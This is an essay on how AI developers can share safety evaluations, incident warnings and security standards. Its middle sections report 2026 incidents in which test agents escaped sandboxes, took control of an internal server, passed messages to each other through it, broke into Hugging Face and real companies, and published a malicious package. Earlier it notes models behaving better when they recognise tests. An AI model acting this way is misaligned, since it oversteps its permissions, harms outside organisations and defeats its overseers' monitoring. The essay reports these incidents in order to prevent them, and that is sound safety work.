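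Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which may make them behave better than usual. OpenAI found both o3 and Opus 4 remarking in their written reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. Searching the reasoning for such remarks misses cases where the model doesn't write down its suspicion. A stronger check is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether behaviour gets worse. In March 2026, Anthropic's blog described a "realism win rate", which measures how easily test transcripts can be told apart from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of models during training and actual use.

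**Let the other side check the results.** This is the step I would be least willing to drop, if time were short.

Automatic graders make mistakes, and the tested company has the strongest incentive to find them. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a user posing as a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and an explanation of fair-housing duties, but the grader marked this as a failure. When OpenAI read the answers, it found such errors for every model, but more for the two Claude models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score conversations, which might also have introduced bias. Giving the tested company the full transcripts and two weeks to dispute scores would address much of this error and bias.

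The companies can publish their findings separately, publish a joint report, or keep the results private. Keeping them private is easier to agree on, particularly when a company fears an unfavourable comparison, but outsiders then learn nothing from the results. The main danger with publication is that a company releases only the results that flatter it. To guard against this, the companies can exchange a list of planned tests beforehand and publish it with the results, so that readers notice if any test's results are missing.

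A developer's right to correct errors should also not include a veto over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR under terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company used its veto, the public might never know.

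### How many prompts a comparison needs, and what they cost

Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer to 5 per cent of prompts and another to 8 per cent. A small test could easily miss the difference or get it backwards. The usual standard is 5 per cent significance, which means a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of prompts needed per model is then roughly

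*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With 0.05 and 0.08 this gives about 1,060. Telling 5 per cent from 6.5 per cent takes about 3,800, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

The formula assumes the prompts are independent, and they often aren't. OpenAI's main jailbreak test had 60 questions in roughly 20 variations each, or about 1,200 prompts, but a model that mishandles one wording of a question is more likely to mishandle the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variations and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.1, the 1,200 prompts are equivalent to only about 410 independent ones, slightly too few to tell 5 per cent from 10. The scheming tests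 had 1,300 runs per model but only 13 scenarios, so a model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the others would average 7.7 per cent.

The computing needed to compare two models costs only about $150. This estimate assumes 1,060 prompts of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and answers of 2,000 tokens each, including the reasoning. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, running the prompts costs about $56 for each model, and having a similar model grade the answers adds about $21.

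Long conversations cost more because the models process the whole conversation again at each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 50 investigations of 100 turns cost about $2,650 per model tested, including both the investigator and its target, or $10,600 for four models.

Suppose each company assigns four researchers for a month, at $40,000 each, and pays for 200 hours of legal work at $1,000 an hour. The total is $360,000 per company, thirty-four times the larger computing bill. These figures are guesses, but even if computing cost ten times as much, it would be less than a third of the staff and legal bill. A second exercise could reuse most of the legal work, so it is a pity that the 2026 contract came to nothing.

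### Testing without a deal between rivals

Two companies can use a common benchmark without negotiating with each other. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Common benchmarks help because companies that report results on different tests are very hard to compare.

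MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It has 24,000 English prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, and MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers can't train on them. AI graders judge the answers, and each system receives a grade from Poor to Excellent, based mainly on how its failure rate compares with that of a reference system. If the 12,000 secret prompts were independent, they would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of about 5.8 per cent. MLCommons added a French version in 2025 and an early version of a jailbreak benchmark later that year. Because the original benchmark uses single prompts, it can't detect the kind of behaviour that emerged in Anthropic's 100-turn conversations.

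Newer benchmarks do test agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that puts leading models through 17 safety benchmarks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences between the best-scoring models mean little.

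Shared software reduces staff time, the largest cost of these evaluations. The UK institute released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, in May 2024. An Inspect test consists of a set of prompts, a procedure for getting the model to respond and a method of scoring. The same test can run on models from different developers, and Inspect logs every message and score, so the tested company can see what happened. A companion library offers more than a hundred ready-made tests. Anthropic built Petri, the automated investigator it released in October 2025, on Inspect, and in January 2026 it added 70 scenarios to Petri, along with measures to make tests harder to recognise. Inspect doesn't give evaluators access to a model or require anyone to publish results. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that more standard tooling would make the next one easier.

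Government institutes can test models that a developer would hesitate to show a rival. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the American and British institutes jointly evaluated it, running separate but complementary tests and giving OpenAI their findings, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. By mid-2025, institutes from a wider group of countries had also run three joint exercises, the third on agents.

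This arrangement depends on developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The American institute still has voluntary agreements with five developers, but joint testing requires both governments to have access to the same model.

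The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might eventually fill this gap. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the body would test advanced models before deployment, and traces the talks to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The companies intend to set it up without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could spare rivals from handing unreleased models to each other, but it would need safeguards to stop a founding company from suppressing an unwelcome result.

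## Exchanging information about incidents and vulnerabilities

A shared evaluation finds only the faults its testers thought to look for. Some faults turn up by accident, often during unrelated tests, and other developers can learn from them only if someone reports them.

### Telling rivals and telling the authorities

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent future problems. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has happened, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the affected company's technical, legal and security staff.

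The distinction matters most for near misses. A reporting law needs a threshold to keep the authority from receiving more false alarms than it can handle, and most near misses fall below any sensible threshold. Rivals can still learn a lot from them, so the Forum wants companies to share them voluntarily. It also warns that companies will tell their rivals less if doing so automatically creates a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow, but the point about incentives seems right, because corporate lawyers would probably advise against sharing information if that created a legal duty.

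### What the Forum's members exchange

The March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as a new jailbreak. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the information covered includes who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as acting autonomously, offensive hacking or helping with biological weapons.

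Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as designing evaluations or training a model to close a known safety gap. Without this rule, a developer could use a collection of a rival's jailbreaks in its marketing.

When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Frontier Model Forum also took the simpler step of making sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them.

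The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

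Outsiders have to take this on trust, because the Forum's two accounts don't include the number of items exchanged, the names of the senders, the time each warning took, or any example of a fix. It isn't possible to tell from outside whether all six members contribute or only two do.

The three categories also leave out flaws in a model's surroundings, such as a test environment with an unintended internet connection. They cover only flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous abilities of models. One could report what the model did in that environment as a capability of concern, but an engineer who found only the open connection might reasonably conclude that the agreement didn't apply.

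### The break-ins of 2026

During 2026, models from four of the Forum's six members broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the model typically has to break into a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

| Models | When it happened | How they reached the internet | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Connection left open in a test built by Irregular | September |
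| Anthropic: three other models | April onwards | Connection left open in tests built by Irregular | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini | May | Connection left open in a test run by Irregular | 18 September |
| OpenAI: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | Unknown flaw in a server inside OpenAI | 21 July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models under test at the UK's AISI | 25–28 July | AISI gave them access on purpose | 4 August |
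| Meta: one model | Before 5 August | Connection left open in a test run by Irregular | 5 August |

OpenAI had the most warning. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report trace the trouble to May, when AI agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplies software packages. By 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed around the same time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents overloaded the server on 4 July, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it.

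According to its technical report, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July about the flaw that had given the agents this control. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet through a different flaw on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

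Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it identified the target as real.

Google's case looks much like the attack by Opus 4.7. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company again shared its name with a real one, and that Gemini got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using credentials it found in public. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that a single test scenario, which used a real company's name by accident, affected several of its customers. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's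 incident to a configuration error. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a similar incident at Irregular, separate from the one involving Hugging Face.

UK AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison (2026).

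Taken together, the companies' accounts suggest that models went looking for outside systems because they were stuck, which is easy to miss in any single account. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both turned to the internet after failing to reach their simulated targets. Anthropic reported in September that the early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. An exchange that collected such accounts as they came in could have spotted this pattern sooner. The remedy takes little effort, since a tester can check that a task has a solution before setting it.

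### Writing and sending a warning

Suppose OpenAI had written to the Forum's other members on 6 July, the day it wrote to JFrog. The record below uses only facts that someone at OpenAI knew by then, although perhaps no one person knew them all.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | First notice, 6 July 2026. We are still investigating. |
| What happened | During cybersecurity tests in late June and early July, AI agents took administrator control of an internal server that supplies software to test machines. They also used it to leave each other messages. |
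| Earlier signs | In late May a team saw agents reach the internet from environments that should have been closed. |
| Causes so far | A flaw in the server software, which we have reported to its maker. Many test machines also shared one login. |
| Not known | Whether agents entered any outside organisation's systems. |
| Please check | Can any of your test machines reach the internet, directly or through a shared server? Do records of past tests contain outside addresses? Please put the same questions to contractors who run tests for you. |
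| Handling | For security and testing staff, and for testing contractors. Use for safety and security only. |
| Reply by 13 July | Not applicable; not yet checked; checked and found nothing; or checked and found something. If you have checked, tell us what you searched. |

A company can send such a record only if someone there recognises that there is something to report, so the members have to agree in advance on what counts. The definition should be simple enough for an on-call engineer to apply at night. "A model did something outside the environment we gave it, or could have" would cover every case in the table except perhaps AISI's, where the environment included the internet. It would also have covered what OpenAI's team saw in late May.

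The sender then removes anything that identifies it or would help an attacker, including the names of staff and customers, the model's name, and the working details of the flaw. In a group of six, this does little to hide the sender's identity from the other members, because each recipient knows that the sender is one of five companies. Removing these details mainly limits the damage if the record leaks.

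Removing too much detail from a warning can make it useless. If Anthropic had sent a warning about its own break-ins without naming Irregular, Google and Meta would have missed the fact most useful to them, that the company testing their models had left a connection open. A reasonable rule is to name any supplier that several recipients might share, after giving that supplier a day or two to respond.

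Companies can borrow their handling rules from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that computer-security teams already use. Red means that only the named recipients may see a message, amber that they may pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need it, green that it may circulate in the wider community, and clear that anyone may publish it. AI developers would have to add explicit permission to tell testing contractors. Transcripts of the incident need stricter treatment than the warning, because they may contain stolen credentials or a working attack. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts, which is sensible because it is hard to negotiate well during an emergency.

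An intermediary can remove the sender's name, check that the record contains no commercial secrets and keep track of the replies. The Forum has the legal and technical arrangements to do this, but in July 2026 a shared supplier, Irregular, seems to have passed on the news instead. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, and Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month, at most four days later. There is no sign that a formal scheme was involved. Contractors that test several developers' models are well placed to notice a shared fault, and their contracts should require them to pass on such news.

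The last step is to find out whether recipients acted. Anthropic's first review shows why they should also be asked to describe their search. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from other runs with internet access, including the January break-in. Staff discovered the break-in in August only because they were assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator. If asked in July, Anthropic would have said in good faith that it had checked and found three incidents.

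### Which break-ins could the warning have prevented?

All three of Google's incidents had already happened by 6 July, as had the January break-in and the earliest of Anthropic's other incidents. A warning sent that day could not have prevented them, but it could have led the companies to find them sooner. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and notified Irregular six days after it. At the same pace, a warning on 6 July would have led Anthropic to notify Irregular by about 12 July, fifteen days earlier than it did. The organisations whose systems the models had entered could have changed their stolen passwords that much sooner.

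The two sets of events with published dates after 6 July are the Hugging Face intrusion and the episode at AISI. A letter to rivals wouldn't have restrained the models responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, because they were OpenAI's own. Still, the record contains the line "Not known: whether agents entered any outside organisation's systems", and one of the five recipients might have asked about it before OpenAI's tests had been running again for long. A separate warning to Hugging Face might have done more. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face login tokens they had found exposed in public, and the July attack began with fourteen more. Hugging Face could have searched for such tokens and cancelled them. But OpenAI would have had to notice the activity in May, and its report doesn't make clear whether anyone did.

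The warning would probably not have stopped the events at AISI, which isn't a member of the Forum and wouldn't have received it. Those events also began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly disclosed what its models had done. AISI hadn't left a connection open by mistake, so advice to look for one wouldn't have helped. It needed advice to tell the model exactly which systems it may touch and to have it monitored by something that can stop it.

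A warning about the January break-in could have prevented far more. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, with a connection that should have been closed. If anyone had noticed the break-in in January and Irregular had then checked all its tests, the check could have prevented Anthropic's three later incidents, Google's three, and Meta's if that came later. This was the best opportunity, and it was lost because nobody noticed the break-in, which an agreement between rivals would not have changed.

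Detection is hard when the bad runs are this rare. Anthropic's first review found six among 141,006. Suppose staff had read a random sample instead, a fraction *f* of all the runs. The chance of missing all six is about (1 − *f*)⁶, so a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one requires

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

which is about 55,000 transcripts. Many of these tests go on for hundreds of turns. Few companies would do this on the off chance, and Anthropic admits that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample. A warning makes the search affordable because it tells staff what to look for. A computer can search millions of transcripts for outside addresses and pass a small share of them on for closer reading.

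A warning can also help a company with a different fault, as OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic, but only if the warning is broad enough. If OpenAI had sent out only a notice to update the package server, Anthropic would have updated its own copy, if it had one, and learned nothing about Irregular. The sample record therefore includes the broader question of whether a test machine can reach the internet at all.

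### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

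Most of the 2026 break-ins probably fall outside this definition, because nobody has reported any deaths or injuries. The possible exception is OpenAI's, in which its agents forged administrator credentials on the company's own server. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to property, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach. But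 the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may cover much of what happened in 2026. The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Neither law requires the authority to pass a report on to other developers. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests and has the Office of Emergency Services publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. A company whose containment failed in February might not read about a rival's similar accident until the following winter. Regulators could do better at little cost by removing the names from the technical part of a report and sending it to every developer within a week.

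It isn't clear whether regulators received any reports about the break-ins at Irregular. The Record reported in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified a regulator. Google thought the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

In a letter about the incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal disclosure obligations covering model evaluations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, would add little disclosure. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only for a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they occur outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors cite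 the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to pass it, but it wouldn't have required OpenAI to report that intrusion.

### How an exchange goes wrong

All four developers whose models broke out had signed the Forum's agreement sixteen months earlier, but Anthropic attributes its review to OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI probably sent its fellow members no confidential warning, because until 20 July the people who could have sent one hadn't understood what was going on. It's still possible that OpenAI sent one and nobody has mentioned it.

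Delays like this begin inside the company. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance of those signs. An agreement to share information with rivals is of little use until information can travel within the company itself. A company can test this cheaply by planting a harmless fake incident and timing how long news of it takes to reach the person who writes to the Forum.

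Companies also delay because they want to understand an incident before they describe it, which is reasonable. In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and regretted making such strong claims. But the July account did no harm to anyone checking their own test environments, because its advice to look for open connections was still right. A first notice should go out within days and cover only what happened and what others should check, with the explanation following when it is ready.

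Vagueness is harder to excuse. Irregular published its findings in August, but gave no total number of incidents and wrote of "several" cases and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He also found that the post gave three different explanations for the unlucky company name: a failed check, an obscure website that any check might have missed, and a website that appeared after the check. Each would require a different fix. AISI's report on its own incident named the models and gave the number of incidents and the times staff detected them, so legal concerns evidently did not prevent AISI from publishing these details.

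Irregular may have had less freedom than AISI, because the incidents also involved its customers. Irregular says it timed its report to follow public comments from all relevant customers. Yet Google, whose incidents Irregular traces to the same security issues, said nothing publicly until 18 September. A contractor that has to wait for every customer to comment, or avoid discussing those that haven't, will struggle to publish a precise report.

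Members that receive information but never share any are the hardest to deal with, because they may have had nothing to share. The Forum could ask each member for a short quarterly statement, signed by a named executive, that lists what it has shared or confirms that it had nothing to share. Staying silent about a known incident would then require an executive to sign a false statement, which most won't do just to avoid the small effort of reporting. Expelling a company that never contributes would be a mistake, since the public still benefits when that company fixes faults it learned about from others.

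Excluding organizations from information sharing does more damage than free-riding. A warning that circulates among six companies doesn't reach SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers, or the testers AISI and Irregular. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, which would help with the developers but not the testers, and most of the trouble in 2026 occurred on testers' machines.

Many warnings don't need to be confidential. Details of an unpatched software flaw have to stay within a small circle because attackers would use them, but advice to check for an open internet connection gives an attacker almost nothing. On 31 August Anthropic published the practices it now asks of outside testers. It asks them to keep evaluations off the internet by default and verify this before each one, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that every task has a solution.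 Prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. Any developer or testing firm can follow this advice without joining an information-sharing group.

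## Agreeing on common security standards

Anthropic's advice to its outside testers amounts to a small security standard, but other developers can ignore it. Whether a common standard would be nearly free depends mostly on how capable a thief it has to stop.

### RAND's five levels and what came after

The usual security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research institute. A summary of the same name by Irregular, one co-author's firm, counts 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. The RAND report estimates which attackers could carry out each one and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

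| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

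Later work has extended this scale without replacing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into specific controls. The draft is an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind a model, which can leak in a brief conversation. It finds that the two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company practice, while the two highest could require isolated buildings, limits on travel and remote work, and years of preparation.

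### Cheap controls and costly ones

A hardware login key is a small device that staff need to log in, so a stolen password is useless by itself. Two $50 keys for each of 5,000 employees cost $500,000. Access logs, which record who opened the model weights and when, are also cheap, but they help only if someone reads them.

Signing a model lets others check that nobody has altered it. Signing software computes a short fingerprint of every file in the model, and the developer signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone who loads the model can recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the signed list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free signing tool in April 2025, built with Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer. Signing doesn't stop theft, and if someone poisoned a model during training, its signature will still be valid.

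Limiting how much data can leave a data centre slows the theft of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. But a data centre that generates a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs to send out only 32 megabits a second. If the developer capped outgoing data at that rate, copying the model would take almost three days, even if the thief used the whole connection and customers got no replies.

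Thiergart and colleagues describe a much more costly version of security, in which the network has no connection to the outside world. Any system that touches the weights sits in a further isolated enclave inside a single building, which has to meet rules written for American intelligence facilities. Outgoing data is again limited, but by a physical limit that should hold even if every other defence fails, and larger transfers have to leave on encrypted disks. They acknowledge in the draft that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. "Limit outgoing data" can therefore be a cheap rule or an extremely expensive one, and a standard has to specify which.

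Suppose cheap controls cost a developer $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance that its model is stolen from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the controls save it an average of $15 million a year, which more than covers their cost. Suppose defences against state attackers cost another $500 million a year and cut the chance from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. These save the company only $4 million a year on average. A theft would have to cost society $125 billion to justify the expense. That is possible if the model could help build weapons, but a company won't spend that much to prevent losses that fall mostly on others.

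These figures are guesses, but they show why proposals for the highest level usually involve the government. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. The experts consulted for the paper rated an open library of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, followed by specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests.

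Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that AI developers can't influence a chip's design once it is finished. Five developers could take a step towards the highest security level now by sending chipmakers the same list of requirements. Agreeing on the list would take a few meetings, and a shared request would give chipmakers more reason to listen.

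### Why the least careful developer matters

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of dike along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection is

*S* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

where each *x* is the height of one resident's dike. Building higher than the lowest neighbour is a waste, but everyone gains if all of them build higher together. This is an assurance problem. Hal Varian, another economist, applied the idea to computer systems in 2004. He showed that when the weakest link determines how secure a system is, the result depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Among AI developers, that is the company with little to lose from a theft, or the one for which protection is unusually expensive.

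Theft of AI models fits this picture only partly. If any stolen frontier model would do about the same harm, the public should care about the chance of at least one theft:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

where each *p* is one developer's yearly chance of losing its model. If all five face a 2 per cent chance, *P* is 9.6 per cent. If four of them cut theirs to 0.5 per cent, it falls to 3.9 per cent, and if all five do, to 2.5 per cent.

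Once four of the five developers have upgraded, the fifth accounts for about half of the remaining risk. But its upgrade would reduce the total risk by only about 1.5 percentage points, barely more than each of the other four upgrades did. By this calculation, four willing developers have no reason to wait for a reluctant fifth.

The formula assumes that thefts are independent, which is doubtful because attackers choose their targets. If the four upgrades divert thieves to the fifth developer and raise its risk from 2 to 5 per cent, *P* is 6.9 per cent, and more than half of the improvement is lost. If the fifth developer's risk reaches 7.8 per cent, the group is no safer than before the upgrades. The more freely attackers can switch targets, the more the industry resembles Hirshleifer's island, and the more sense it makes for careful developers to give the laggard free tools and staff time.

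Thefts can also share a cause, such as a flaw in software that all five developers use, or a common supplier like Irregular. Suppose half of each developer's 2 per cent risk comes from a cause that would hit all five at once. The chance of at least one theft falls to 5.9 per cent, because thefts tend to happen together. But the chance of losing all five models in the same year rises from about one in 300 million to one in 100. That increase hardly matters if the first theft does nearly all the harm, but it matters a great deal if intruders alter the models instead of copying them, because customers would then have no clean model to switch to.

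### Writing the standard

A standard can prescribe controls ("everyone logs in with a hardware key") or outcomes ("ten professionals with $1 million can't steal the weights"). Controls are easier to check, but they go out of date, and a company can meet every requirement and still be insecure. OpenAI, for example, thought its test environment was isolated when it wasn't.

People want outcomes, but these are hard to prove. If ten hired teams try to steal the weights and all fail, an attempt's true chance of success could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 2 per cent would take 149 failed attempts in a row. For the cheap controls, a sensible compromise is to prescribe each one and require a quick test that it works.

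| Control | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Nobody reaches weights or training code without one | Try to log in with a correct password alone |
| Signed files | Servers refuse any model whose signature fails | Change one byte in a copy and try to load it |
| Access logs | Every reading of the weights leaves a record that the reader can't delete | Open the weights unannounced and time the response |
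| Outgoing data | Systems that hold weights stay under a set limit | Try to send out a dummy file as large as the model |

The people writing a common standard also have to decide when its rules start to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises controls based on RAND's report "if and when" its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. Waiting can work for login keys, which a company can hand out in a week, but not for a secure building, which would be finished years after the dangerous model.

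Self-declaration is the cheapest way to show compliance. It has some credibility where false statements are illegal, as under California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Outside certification is more credible but slower, and an auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient. ARI, a policy non-profit, proposes government-supervised private verifiers, which would reduce that problem. Developers could start with self-declaration and have an outsider run the four tests in the table once a year, which would probably take days rather than months.

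Companies that sell worldwide already face several standards, and agreeing on a single text acceptable to the US, the EU and every developer could take years. Mutual recognition is faster, because an auditor checks a control once and every scheme that requires it accepts the result. Much of the work of matching controls across standards has already been done. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND links SL3 to NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 to its rules for high-impact systems. Companies could pick the easiest scheme and call it equivalent, so recognition should apply to individual controls and not to whole certificates.

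### Who has adopted what

According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 1 July 2026 that the White House and developers were in advanced talks on voluntary safety and security standards for new models. The order behind the talks, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June, mainly sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. It does not set a standard for how developers protect their own systems.

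The resulting framework may come a little closer to a common security standard. Submitted models reportedly have to stay in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed a draft on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House finalised the framework that month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) but had still not released it by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

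A common standard is of little use if auditors, customers and most developers can't read it. The government could publish the rules on storage and logging without revealing anything about its classified tests, and other developers could then adopt those rules.

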